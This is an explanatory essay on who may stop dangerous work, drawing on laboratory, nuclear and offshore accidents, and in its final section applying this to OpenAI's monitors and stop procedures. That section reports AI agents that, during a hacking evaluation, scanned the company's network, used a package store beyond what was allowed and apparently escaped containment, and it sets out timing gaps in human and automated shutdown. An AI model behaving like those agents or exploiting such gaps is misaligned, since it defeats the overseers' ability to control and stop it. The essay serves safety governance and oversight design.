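In January 2008, the door between a procedure room and the chemical shower failed twice in a BSL-4 laboratory at the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston. *Door Failure Shuts Down UTMB Biohazard Lab*, in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, reports that an alarm sounded when the door opened and that an engineer in a biohazard suit went to inspect it. Five to seven experiments were under way. A spokesperson said that no infectious organism escaped and that the rooms on either side of the door were empty.

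The shower has a second door, so one door could fail without opening a path to the outside. This is the main reason for having an airlock, and it holds as long as the same fault does not affect both doors. The university kept the laboratory closed to new experiments until it found the cause, and planned to fumigate the laboratory. The closure was probably justified despite the lost research, because an airtight door that had opened twice for no known reason could open again with someone in the shower.

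Another accident at CDC in 2008 involved an autoclave, a machine that sterilises equipment and waste with hot steam. It sits in the wall of a laboratory, with one door on the contaminated side and one on the clean side. The clean-side door opened unexpectedly, exposing a repair worker to used laundry and bedding from infected mice that the machine had not finished sterilising. CDC told the worker to shower, disinfected his clothes, wallet and watch, and sent him for a medical evaluation.

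The cause dated from the construction of the building, which opened in 2005. The installers had put the autoclave in backwards, so the manual override controls for its two doors were the wrong way round. The fault could go unnoticed for years because nobody needs the override while the machine works normally. It became dangerous during a malfunction, when people were most likely to use the override.

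An independent manual release is therefore only useful if somebody has operated it and watched the correct door open. The test has to cover both sides of every door. Opening a sealed door breaks containment, so staff in a working laboratory would first have to stop work and disinfect the rooms. The test is easiest to do before any virus arrives, and a reversed control would have been obvious then.

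### Backup power that could not reach the building

On June 8, 2007, lightning struck in and around the CDC building that housed the new BSL-4 suite. According to GAO, construction workers on a neighbouring site had earlier cut a cable that grounded the building's electrical system, and CDC had not noticed. The lightning tripped the building's circuit breakers, which cut it off from both the normal supply and the backup generators. The fans that maintain the suite's negative pressure stopped. For about an hour, until staff reset the breakers, the suite had only batteries for functions such as emergency lighting. No virus was in the suite at the time.

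Before this outage, some CDC engineers had questioned the decision to put the agency's generators in a central plant serving many buildings. They would have preferred simpler generators next to the laboratory. After the outage, CDC studied the question and concluded that the central plant was more reliable and cost less. In July 2008, a bird flew into a transformer, and the failure of one generator prevented the others from supplying power. The fans in buildings with level 3 laboratories stopped for about an hour.

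CDC tested the backup system every month, as the building code required. It gave GAO calculations of the system's theoretical reliability, but no record of a real outage in which the generators had worked as designed. The two failures suggest that the calculations missed something, perhaps because a monthly test with intact breakers and cables does not reproduce the conditions of a real emergency. They do not prove that local generators would have done better, since those can fail too. CDC now tests the electrical grounding annually.

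A power cut of this kind is especially awkward in a building with magnetic locks, because the doors unlock just as the inward airflow stops. The designer can give the locks their own batteries, but then people inside depend on the electronics to let them out. A release button that directly cuts the current to the lock mostly solves this problem, because it lets people out during an outage while the door stays locked from the outside. Staff still have to test and replace the batteries.

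### The carbon dioxide release in Idaho

The deadliest of these accidents happened on July 28, 1998, at a federal laboratory in Idaho, where 13 people were preparing for maintenance on electrical equipment. A carbon dioxide system with fifty-five 100-pound cylinders protected the equipment from fire. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1998), an operator asked at the briefing whether they should remove the electric control heads from the cylinders, which would have made a release physically impossible. The operator was told that disabling the system at the fire panel would prevent a discharge for any reason.

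Site rules from 1982 required staff to remove the control heads before work that might set off the fire system. Federal rules barred employers from relying on push buttons, selector switches or similar devices to isolate a hazard during maintenance. Staff had a newer draft procedure for the fire system but did not use it because they thought it was too restrictive.

At about 6:11 p.m., seconds after the operators opened the last of eight circuit breakers, carbon dioxide came out. The investigators thought an electrical disturbance might have activated the control heads. Within seconds, nobody could see. The gas made up about half of the air, which cut the oxygen from 21% to about 10.5%. Even the 30% carbon dioxide needed to put out a fire is lethal, because the gas is poisonous and also displaces oxygen.

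Eight people escaped, most of them through a door that happened to be open because cables for portable lights ran through it. The other five lost consciousness inside, and one electrician died. One of the five had been looking for a different exit and had put his hand through a wired-glass window just past that exit.

Two warnings should have sounded before the discharge. The first required the fire panel to receive a valid signal to start the system, but none arrived. The second should have come from a switch that sensed pressure in the gas pipe, whatever had released the gas, but nobody had installed it. A mechanical device was supposed to hold the gas back for 25 seconds after it entered the pipe. If the device worked, which the investigators had yet to test, the switch would have given everyone 25 seconds' warning. That is long enough to walk 30 metres at an ordinary pace, but the workers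 would first have had to recognise the alarm. In interviews, they described it variously as a buzzer, a bell and a siren.

The discharging gas itself should trigger the alarm, because an alarm triggered by the release order won't sound if gas escapes without one. Delaying the release lets a fire burn for another 25 seconds, which is a minor drawback for electrical equipment. A physical lockout is riskier because it leaves the equipment without automatic protection while people work on it. But those people can usually see or smell a fire, and somebody can stand by with an extinguisher.

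The surest protection is to avoid filling occupied rooms with a lethal gas. Accidents with carbon dioxide fire systems caused 63 deaths and 89 injuries between 1975 and August 1998, according to a draft US Environmental Protection Agency study that the investigators quoted. The Idaho building had once served a reactor that had been inactive since 1982, and the investigators criticised the failure to reconsider whether the building still needed such a system. Data centres often use gases that people can survive breathing at the concentrations needed to put out a fire. Boston University chose water mist for its BSL-4 suite. Mist uses little water, a considerable advantage there because the suite's waste treatment system has to sterilise the water and can treat only one 1,500-gallon tank at a time.

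### Rescuers on the wrong side of the door

The same power cut that darkened the Idaho building also delayed the rescue. Until 1993, the site kept breathing apparatus in the building and nearby. It then moved the equipment to a central emergency building, partly to save money. On the day of the accident, that building had no power because of the maintenance, and staff had disabled the automatic start of its generator. The van with the breathing apparatus was behind an electric garage door, and the chain for opening the door by hand did not work. U.S. Department of Energy investigators found that another 11 sets were left in a dark break room.

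It took about five minutes to start the generator and open the door, and the van arrived 13 minutes after the discharge. By then, colleagues had gone in without breathing apparatus, some holding their breath, and brought out three of the five. They reached one of the three through a door that staff normally kept locked, but whose lock happened to be broken, which probably saved his life. Teams with breathing apparatus brought out the last two about 20 minutes after the discharge, and one of the two could not be revived.

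Rescue equipment should be behind a door that people can open without power, and they should test this beforehand with the power off. Keeping some equipment near each hazard costs more than a central store and means leaving more doors unlocked or giving more people keys. This raises the risk of theft, but a stolen air tank would do far less harm than a locked garage did in Idaho.

On October 4, 2021, Facebook's physical security slowed its recovery from an outage that took its services offline for about six hours. A faulty command during routine maintenance had disconnected the company's data centres from one another. News reports described employees whose door badges had stopped working. Engineers could not repair the network remotely because their tools depended on it, so Facebook had to send people to the data centres. In its account of the outage, Facebook said that the buildings were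 hard to enter by design, that the equipment was hard to alter even for someone standing in front of it, and that arranging secure access took extra time. The company still considered the everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

That tradeoff may be reasonable for a social network that has already gone offline, but it is worse if the machines behind the door are running an agent that keeps acting while people try to get in. An AI company could also lock itself out by deliberately cutting its network to contain an agent, if its badge readers, staff chat and shutdown tools all used that network.

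A separate emergency network would avoid this, but it would give an intruder or an agent another way in. A metal key kept by a guard has no software to fail. But someone could steal or copy it, and the guard would have to know who is allowed to ask for it at five in the morning.

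## Who inside a hazardous facility may order a stop

A guard with an emergency key has to know who may ask for it, and an operator has to know who may order a shutdown. Facilities settle this with decision rights, a written statement of who may pause, isolate, shut down or restart the work. Some facilities let almost everyone on site stop the work, while others reserve that power for a few senior posts. There is a good argument for giving it to almost everyone, but it depends on stops causing little disruption, which is not true of every stop.

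### From the worker to the fire chief

Stop-work authority is a worker's right to halt a task they judge dangerous, without prior permission. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Safety and Health Program* sets out this right for contractors' staff at US Department of Energy sites. Workers may decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to them and that there is no time for the normal reporting procedure. They may also stop work when they discover that employees face imminent danger or another serious hazard. Employers may not punish them for either, and some contractors that break the rules can be fined up to $121,876 for each day of a violation.

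Workers must use their right to stop a job "in a justifiable and responsible manner" and follow their employer's approved procedures, so someone who stops a job by mistake may have to show that the mistake was reasonable. The right covers only dangers to employees, so a worker who noticed that a task threatened only the neighbours would need to rely on another rule.

The department introduced these rules in 2006, eight years after the carbon dioxide release at its Idaho laboratory. They might not have prevented that accident. An operator had asked the right question at the briefing and received a confident but wrong answer, so a right to stop work would have helped only if the operator had still doubted that answer.

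Only licensed operators and senior operators may handle a reactor's controls, according to an archived rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Plant procedures generally give the operator at the controls the authority, and the duty, to shut the reactor down if its safety is in doubt. A senior operator directs the operators and can also approve a departure from the plant's licence in an emergency. According to the eCFR, the plant may depart from its licence if the public needs immediate protection and nobody can immediately see an equally good way to provide it within the licence. At least a senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. This power may matter most after the shutdown, when the core still needs cooling.

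A senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure from a nuclear plant's licence conditions or technical specifications. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice to the industry, explains that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, such as the emergency director, who leads the plant's response. The director needs neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement, so the decision can pass to someone who knows the reactor less well. An industry template tried to prevent this by requiring the director to get a senior operator's approval, which the commission accepts but does not require. The notice does not say how long a senior operator should spend finding out whether anyone more senior is available.

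For some newer reactor designs, the authority extends to more junior staff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* distinguishes plants that depend on their staff to limit an accident from plants that are largely self-reliant. At a self-reliant plant, a "generally licensed reactor operator" may approve an emergency departure from the licence. This makes sense if staff there have fewer ways to make an accident worse.

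US laboratories that hold select agents, the viruses, bacteria and toxins that the government regulates most strictly, must appoint a responsible official, whom the government approves after a security check. The eCFR requires the official to have authority to act for the institution and to be physically present, not just reachable by phone or video, in order to respond promptly to incidents. An alternate may act when the official is away. The authority to act for the institution presumably includes stopping an experiment, though the rules do not list this among the official's duties.

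These laboratories also need a written emergency plan. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incident response* requires the plan to set out people's roles and the lines of authority, and to include contact details for the building's owner and its head of security. The laboratory must keep the plan in the workplace, where employees can read it. The rule lets each laboratory decide its own lines of authority, so a laboratory could let any technician halt an experiment or reserve that power for the responsible official.

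Once the fire brigade arrives, an outside incident commander usually takes over the emergency response. OSHA's rules for emergencies with hazardous substances put the senior responder in charge and provide for a safety official. This official may halt any part of the response that puts people in imminent danger, and must then tell the commander at once. The commander may never have been inside the building, so the Federal Select Agent Program's *Incident Response Plan* advises laboratories to meet local responders beforehand and agree on who does what. At a nuclear plant, a fire chief may direct the firefighters but is not licensed to operate the controls.

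| Post | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worker at a US Department of Energy site | Decline a task, or stop work that endangers employees | Has to follow the employer's procedures |
| Reactor operator | Shut the reactor down | Usually cannot approve a departure from the licence |
| Senior operator | Approve an emergency departure from the licence | The decision passes to more senior staff if they are available |
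| Emergency director | Lead the plant's response and approve departures | May know less about the reactor than the operators do |
| Responsible official | Act for a laboratory that holds select agents | The rules do not spell out a power to stop work |
| Outside incident commander | Direct the emergency response | Depends on staff to explain the hazard |

### The case for letting the nearest person stop

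The argument for putting the power to stop as low as possible has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The person nearest to a danger usually sees it first.
2. Asking for permission takes time, and the harm may grow meanwhile.
3. A needless stop is cheap, and people can reverse it.
4. Therefore the nearest competent person may stop the work, and only someone more senior may restart it.

The person who sees a danger first may see only part of it. One US nuclear plant told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1994) that its shift supervisor keeps the broadest view of the plant and does not become totally involved in any single operation during an emergency. An operator at a panel may notice a falling water level before the supervisor does, but the supervisor is more likely to know if someone is draining that tank on purpose.

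This is why the conclusion says "competent", though in a BSL-4 laboratory the word excludes hardly anyone who works there alone. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) describes health checks that can take two months and background investigations that take three months to two years. A mentor then supervises the newcomer inside for many hours before a committee and the laboratory's director consider independent access. If a laboratory trusts people to handle Ebola virus alone after this process, it can surely trust them to stop the work.

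Requiring permission can prevent a necessary stop as well as delay it. Suppose three people must approve a stop in turn. Each has a 90% chance of being reachable in time and, once reached, a 90% chance of agreeing to a stop that is necessary. All three will approve it only 53% of the time (0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81), so nearly half of the necessary stops don't happen, even though nobody in the chain is especially slow or careless.

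The third premise is the weakest. Someone who halts a sample preparation may lose a morning's work, while disconnecting a drilling rig from its well can cost millions of dollars. The threshold for ordering a stop rises with the size of the loss.

The conclusion can also undermine the third premise, because a slow restart makes every stop more expensive. If idle equipment costs $10,000 an hour, a stop that the shift supervisor can lift after half an hour costs $5,000. If the restart has to wait two days for a committee, the same stop costs $480,000. If the possible harm is $200 million, the probability of harm that justifies a stop rises nearly a hundredfold, from 0.0025% to 0.24%. Workers may not calculate this, but they will know how long the last stop kept everyone idle.

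Still, there are good reasons to reserve the restart for someone more senior. Colleagues may press the person who stopped the work to start it again, and a restart can usually wait for a second opinion. Training slides for Canadian reactor staff, on nuceng.ca, list resetting a reactor trip among the operations that the shift supervisor personally approves. After an earthquake strong enough to require a shutdown, a US plant must show the NRC that nothing it needs for safe operation was damaged. The level of approval should depend on why the work stopped. A supervisor could lift a stop once the worry proves unfounded, and the committee would deal with real accidents.

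### Piper Alpha and the platforms that kept producing

Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, exploded at about 10 p.m. on July 6, 1988. The disaster killed 167 men, according to the government's statement in Hansard (1990), the record of the UK Parliament. Pipelines linked Piper to two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, which went on producing oil after the explosion. Their oil entered the same export line as Piper's and kept up the pressure in that line, which led to the burning platform.

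Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, criticised the managers of both platforms for not stopping sooner. Claymore's manager continued for about an hour while he consulted the company's onshore office. He did not strictly need to ask, because a British law of 1971 allowed the manager of an offshore installation to take whatever measures were necessary in an emergency there. But this emergency was on another platform, and the inquiry found both managers poorly prepared for that.

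Stopping the oil would not have removed the gas, which did much of the later damage. The Loss Prevention Bulletin, a journal for chemical engineers, reports that the gas line from Tartan ruptured at about 10:20 p.m. and released roughly three tonnes a second. Another line ruptured at about 10:50, destroying a rescue boat and killing two of its three crew and the six men they had just picked up. The line to Claymore ruptured at about 11:20. It could burst without anybody pumping because it already held gas under pressure. According to Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management*, the line had held gas at about 1,000 psi, nearly 70 times atmospheric pressure, since before a change in operations three days earlier.

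An earlier stop might still have saved lives by reducing the oil that fed the fire. The lines that failed after 50 and 80 minutes might then have lasted longer, giving more people time to escape. An earlier stop probably would not have saved the line from Tartan, which failed after 20 minutes. The delay on Claymore was a serious mistake, but it is easy to overstate how many deaths it caused.

Managers of connected sites could avoid the problem with a rule that doesn't require them to understand what is happening at the other site. For instance, a platform might stop sending oil whenever a neighbouring platform reports an explosion or fails to answer for five minutes. A broken radio would sometimes cause a needless stop, but the companies could agree in advance to accept this. In an emergency, each manager could then follow the rule instead of deciding alone whether to halt a company's income.

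Piper's own fire protection also depended too much on people. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reports Cullen's finding that the platform kept its diesel fire pumps on manual during diving, despite a recommendation to change the practice. Someone therefore had to start them during the disaster. Even if the pumps had started, a substantial number of the nozzles would not have worked because scale had blocked them.

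### Deepwater Horizon and its two commanders

On April 20, 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico surrounded the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. The rig had gas detectors that could set off a general alarm. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the alarm had been set to "inhibited" for a year, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010). He said managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning" (Claims Journal, 2010). When he reported the setting, his supervisors told him the orders were to leave it alone, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*.

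Transocean, which owned the rig, responded with statements from crew members who had heard alarms. These do not necessarily contradict Williams, since people could also sound the general alarm by hand. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* explains that an inhibited detector still sends its warning to the control panel on the bridge. Under this setting, the general alarm did not sound automatically, and whoever was watching the panel had to decide whether to sound it. The crew did not sound the general alarm after two detectors activated, although their procedures required it.

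According to gCaptain, a visit by executives from Transocean and BP, the oil company that had hired the rig, may explain the failure. A senior member of the drilling crew acknowledged that he would have been on the drill floor during key tests if he and the rig's captain had not been showing the executives around. Junior staff may also hesitate to wake a whole rig while their employer's bosses are aboard. That is only a guess about this crew, but a facility could reasonably plan for it by ensuring that visits never draw the people running an operation away from it.

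The drilling crew, who were nearest to the danger, had the power to stop the flow of oil and gas but used it too late. They closed the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, by hand (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2016), but oil and gas had already passed it and kept flowing onto the rig.

The remaining option on the Deepwater Horizon was the emergency disconnect, which should cut the drill pipe, seal the well and release the rig. It was unclear who could order it because the rig had a dual command. An installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the captain took over when it was under way or in an emergency. When the explosions began, authority did not pass to the captain immediately, and he asked the manager for permission to disconnect. Investigators from the U.S. Coast Guard and the federal offshore regulator thought this confusion might have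 affected the decision (U.S. Coast Guard, 2011). Ships and Oil's *Deepwater Horizon Part 3* lists the dual command among the subjects the investigators identified almost at once.

The confusion may not have changed the outcome. A crew member pressed the disconnect button about seven minutes after the first explosion, but the rig stayed attached to the well. The Chemical Safety Board thinks the explosion probably also activated an automatic system for cutting the pipe and sealing the well, which failed too. An order before the explosion might have been more likely to work, but the crew had less than ten minutes between the first mud spilling onto the deck and the explosion. Evacuation worked better than the shutdown. Most of the survivors left using the installed lifesaving equipment, according to testimony reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *JIT found possible operating lapses on Macondo rig,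 panel told*.

The captain's authority depended on everyone agreeing that an emergency had begun, and people tend to disagree about that at first. If the company had let either man order a disconnect at any time, it would have risked an occasional needless and expensive disconnect, but nobody would have had to settle who was in command while the rig was burning.

### Sabotage, blame and waiting for someone else

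If anyone can stop the work, a malicious employee can too. Insiders are a risk in laboratories. The GAO report cites the FBI's allegation that a scientist at a US Army laboratory carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, and notes that nobody had evaluated whether programmes for checking the reliability of laboratory staff worked. However, an insider with access to anthrax could do more harm by other means than by halting an experiment. A malicious stop is usually obvious, and a log can show who ordered it. Letting anyone order a stop is harder to justify when the stop itself would harm people, as shutting down a hospital's computers would, but a facility can restrict stops of that kind.

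Fear of blame is probably a bigger problem than sabotage, because it discourages honest workers from ordering a stop. Written protection helps only if workers trust it. In 1982, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was preparing its rule on emergency departures, Commissioner Thomas Roberts wanted the agency to consider the circumstances carefully before penalising a plant that had used the rule, according to an NRC paper. His request was sensible, because an operator who expects to spend the next year defending a decision has a reason to leave it to someone more senior.

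A survey of Transocean staff suggests how common this fear may be. Reviewers questioned hundreds of employees, on shore and on four rigs, and visited Deepwater Horizon in March 2010, a few weeks before the blowout. They judged the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management. Yet according to the presidential commission on the spill, about 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. This does not mean that 46% were afraid themselves, and the finding concerns reporting a danger, which is easier than stopping work. But if many people hesitated even to report a danger, a formal right to stop work offered less protection than it appeared to.

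The survey measured attitudes, and even a count of actual stops would not show how often workers stop a job when they think they should. A site where workers stopped ten jobs last year might have had ten dangerous jobs or a hundred. A site with no stops may be very safe, or its staff may be too frightened to use their right to stop work. To tell the difference, a company has to ask workers how often they saw something they thought they should stop, then compare that with how often they stopped it.

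Another objection is that if everyone has the power to order a stop, nobody might use it. Darley and Latané studied a similar problem in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They had 52 students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share was 62% among those who thought one other person could hear and 31% among those who thought four others could.

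If each of five people independently has a 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 84%, almost the same as for one person who feels solely responsible. Giving five people the power to order a stop may therefore leave the chance of a stop about the same as giving it to one. In practice the five would not act independently, since each can see that the others are doing nothing. On Piper Alpha, many men died in the accommodation block while waiting for instructions they never received.

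A facility can give everyone the right to order a stop and give one named person the duty to decide whether to stop. That person should have a deadline, so that work does not continue just because they have not decided. Everyone else keeps the right to order a stop in case the named person is absent or wrong.

Stopping can itself be dangerous, as it was in Chernobyl's emergency shutdown. The people nearest to the plant can also stop the wrong thing. At Three Mile Island, operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water because a misleading reading led them to think the reactor had too much, and the core overheated. At Fukushima in 2011, head office told the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into a reactor because the government had not yet approved it, but he only pretended to comply and kept pumping.

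Both cases support separating authority over the work from authority over the equipment that keeps people safe, but neither supports a general rule that the lower or higher rank knows better. Any competent worker might halt an experiment, but nobody should be able to use stop-work authority to switch off the cooling, the ventilation or the air supply to a suit. Only someone who knows what will happen without those functions should change them. A facility has to list the protected functions before an emergency.

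### When two people have to agree

A two-person rule forbids anyone from doing dangerous work alone. It suits control of access to dangerous material, because a thief needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. If one worker in a thousand would steal a virus, and workers' intentions are independent, only about one pair in a million would be two thieves. The real figure is probably higher, since thieves may recruit each other, but the second person still makes theft much harder.

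If two people must agree on an emergency stop, they will miss more real dangers than if either could order it alone, as with two-out-of-two voting in a trip system. They will also be slower. If each takes four minutes on average to decide, and the times are independent and exponentially distributed, the quicker one decides after two minutes on average and the slower one after six, so requiring agreement triples the average delay.

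The number of people who must agree to an action should depend on whether wrongly taking it or wrongly failing to take it would be worse. After Chernobyl, engineers required two keys to bypass the emergency protection on the remaining reactors. The second key makes sense because a bypass is seldom urgent. A single refusal is enough under the NRC's rule for newer reactors, which allows a plant to adjust its output to grid demand only if at least one of an automatic protection system, an automated control system or an operator can immediately refuse demands that threaten safety.

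In 2008, after the FBI's accusation over the anthrax attacks, the directors of the major US BSL-4 laboratories discussed and opposed a rule requiring two people to be present whenever anyone was working inside. *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* (LeDuc, Anderson et al., 2009) argues that people usually work near others anyway, so the rule would matter mainly in the evenings, at weekends and on holidays, when someone might have to go in just to make up the number. Such an observer could distract the worker and make them feel rushed, making an accident more likely.

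The directors preferred video. Cameras can follow a worker through the laboratory, freezers can record who opened them, and staff outside can check the footage later or call for help at once. The directors did want at least two people for tasks where a second person is useful: handling animals (particularly monkeys and apes), working on ladders, moving heavy objects and training.

European laboratory heads agreed that a fixed two-person rule was wrong but were less confident in cameras. Ippolito, Nisii and colleagues (2009), in *European Perspective of 2-Person Rule for Biosafety Level 4 Laboratories*, recommend assessing the risks of each activity before deciding whether it needs two people. They think video can help prevent unauthorised access and theft but does little to ensure that people handle viruses properly. For example, a camera can show that someone has opened a vial but may not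 show a small hole in a glove.

Both groups ran or worked in the laboratories that would have had to find the extra staff, and neither presented accident rates with and without the rule. LeDuc and colleagues point to more than 30 years without a clinical infection in such facilities. That record is good evidence that trained people can work safely, but it is little evidence about theft, which was the reason for proposing the rule. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* (2013) later criticized authorities for not always basing safety rules on documented evidence of effectiveness. The case for cameras also lacks such evidence.

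For emergencies, the risk assessment that Ippolito and colleagues recommend seems the better approach, provided it covers what happens if a worker collapses, since a rescuer from outside would have to put on a suit before going in. If someone working alone at night becomes unable to stop an experiment, nobody else inside can stop it, so the staff outside need both the authority and the controls to do so.

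## Who inside an AI company may stop a model

Federal rules specify who may operate a reactor's controls. AI companies mostly write such rules for themselves, and OpenAI has been revising its own since July 2026. An OpenAI engineer may now stop a dangerous run at any hour, and a board committee can hold back a finished model. In the first hour of an incident, the engineer's decision matters far more than the committee's, and it may depend on the exact wording of the company's procedures.

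### The chain of authority at OpenAI

Sometimes even the user may decide whether a model keeps running. When the monitor on OpenAI's model for long tasks halts a session, the user may let it continue if the alarm was false, so the person who wants the work finished judges the alarm. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved, and judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity. Letting the user decide may be good enough for everyday work, but a hacking evaluation needs someone with less interest in the result to judge the alarm.

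The on-call responders and the safety, security and research teams are above the user. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, is above them. OpenAI says in its technical report that the group assesses what models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision under the 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the whole process.

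| Who | Power to stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring system | Order a job stopped through Control Room | Acts only on some alerts, depending on their severity |
| On-call responder | End an experiment after a severe alert | Free to leave it running at first |
| Safety, security and research teams | Pause an activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes | Unclear whether one team may act if another objects |
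| Safety Advisory Group | Recommend a stop | Leadership decides |
| Chief executive | Order a stop anywhere in the company | Also answers for revenue |
| Safety and Security Committee | Delay or halt a release | Oversees the company, and is not on call |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, provides for response teams that investigate and contain incidents, but it does not name a position with the authority to stop a run. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was an internal prototype. The framework also covers some internal use in which a model might get around human oversight, so it may have applied to the July evaluations. Even then, staff on duty could not have learned from it who was in charge.

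### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, set a time limit for the people on duty. Together with the technical report of August 26, it gives this procedure:

1. A monitor detects something worrying. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.
2. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
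3. The people paged may end the experiment immediately.
4. If they do not, they have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false.
5. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new procedure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a run. On June 27, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run that was scanning OpenAI's network, and nobody had to prove that the agents were harmless. The new procedure would have required that proof within half an hour.

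Even so, the rule might not have stopped that run, because responders could have disagreed about whether the alarm was false. The scanning was real, but one responder could have called the alarm false because the scanning came from a hacking evaluation, not an outside intruder. Another could have called it true because the agents were using the package store in a way nobody had allowed. It would be safer to call an alarm false only if the agent did not do what the monitor reported. That definition would cause more needless pauses, but at $20,000 for a single run, as in the earlier examples, the company could afford many of them.

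If an alert takes 30 minutes to reach staff and they then use their full 30 minutes, an agent working at the pace of the July break-in would take about 160 actions in the hour before anyone pauses it. The delay should usually be shorter. In the September incident, a person was looking at the evidence within about 18 minutes.

In August the requirement covered training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, used tools. For Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, the requirement covered all tool use. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every internal deployment that uses tools.

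### One alert at 3 a.m.

Press reports made the rule sound stricter than it does in OpenAI's own text. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the procedures call for staff to pause the run immediately if they cannot show that the alarm is false. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the run stops. OpenAI wrote that responders first "have the option" to end the activity, and that at a later stage the teams "are expected to pause the activity".

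Suppose a monitor pages an engineer at 3 a.m. because an agent seems to have reached the internet from a closed environment. By 3:30 she has found one network request she cannot explain, and the colleague who wrote the code does not start work until 8.

If the rule allows but does not require her to pause the run, she can leave it running until her colleague arrives. An agent that really had escaped would then have another four and a half hours, or about 730 actions at July's pace. She might still pause the run, but she would have to justify the decision to a research team that had lost a night's work.

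If OpenAI expects the engineer to pause the run, she has to justify letting it continue. A tired engineer who follows the procedure has little to explain the next morning. But if the head of the research team calls at 3:25 to say that he has seen such requests before and they were harmless, she could reasonably treat his call as reason enough to make an exception.

If she must pause the run, the call makes no difference unless he can prove his point in five minutes. He can argue for a restart once the run is safely stopped.

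The table compares the three wordings using invented numbers. In it, staff answer 90% of pages, and engineers who are still unsure after 30 minutes stop the run 40%, 80% or 98% of the time, depending on the wording.

| Wording | Unsure engineers who stop the run | Doubtful runs stopped if an unanswered page has no effect | Doubtful runs stopped if an unanswered page stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|
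| May pause | 40% | 36% | 46% |
| Is expected to pause | 80% | 72% | 82% |
| Must pause | 98% | 88% | 98% |

Changing "may" to "must" more than doubles the share of doubtful runs that stop. The main problem left to fix then becomes getting someone to answer. With "must", 12% of the doubtful runs still continue, ten of those twelve because nobody answered.

"Must" is the better word for single research runs, which can be halted with little loss and easily repeated. It is riskier for a stop that would cut off a hospital, because an engineer with no discretion would have to order it even if she could see it would hurt people. A company could use "must" for the first kind of stop and "is expected to" for the second, as long as the engineer can tell at 3 a.m. which kind it is.

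### When nobody answers

None of the three wordings helps if the engineer misses the alert. In August, OpenAI was still working on infrastructure to end evaluations automatically if the people paged did not respond "within a short period of time". OpenAI described this only for evaluations, though a training run can also be dangerous and costs more to interrupt.

*The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress on September 2 that it was building towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. In the meantime, researchers and security engineers had 30 minutes to check whether an alert was genuine.

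OpenAI has completed part of this. Since November, monitors have been able to order a stop through Control Room without waiting for a person, though The Indian Express reports that this depends on the details and severity of the problem. A timer for unanswered pages would only need to send Control Room the same instruction. But ETV Bharat and The Insider describe only stops ordered by people or monitors, so it is unclear whether an unanswered page can also trigger one.

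The gap is odd because OpenAI has already chosen the cautious default for its machines, which stop answering if Control Room goes down. But if a person fails to respond and the monitor has not triggered a stop, the run presumably continues.

How long a timer should wait before stopping a run depends mostly on what the stop costs. Suppose a severe alert has a 15% chance of being real, and $200 million of harm would build up evenly over 30 hours. Waiting ten more minutes then adds about $167,000 in expected harm. If ending the run costs $20,000, waiting costs more than it could save, so the timer should be as short as possible. If ending the run costs $2 million, waiting is worthwhile if there is at least an 8% chance that somebody will answer and clear the alarm in those ten minutes.

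### Decision rights and the threshold for an emergency

OpenAI acknowledged in August that its decision rights needed improvement. It promised in its technical report to clarify who decides whether to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment, notify other companies or approve a restart. In a post published the same day, it also promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it".

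Before July, OpenAI had one plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents, but the agents' behaviour did not fit either well. The package store's failure looked like a security matter, and those leading the response did not understand the importance of the message board that an internal team had noticed in May. The people who could have recognised the danger apparently worked in a different part of the company from those who could act on it.

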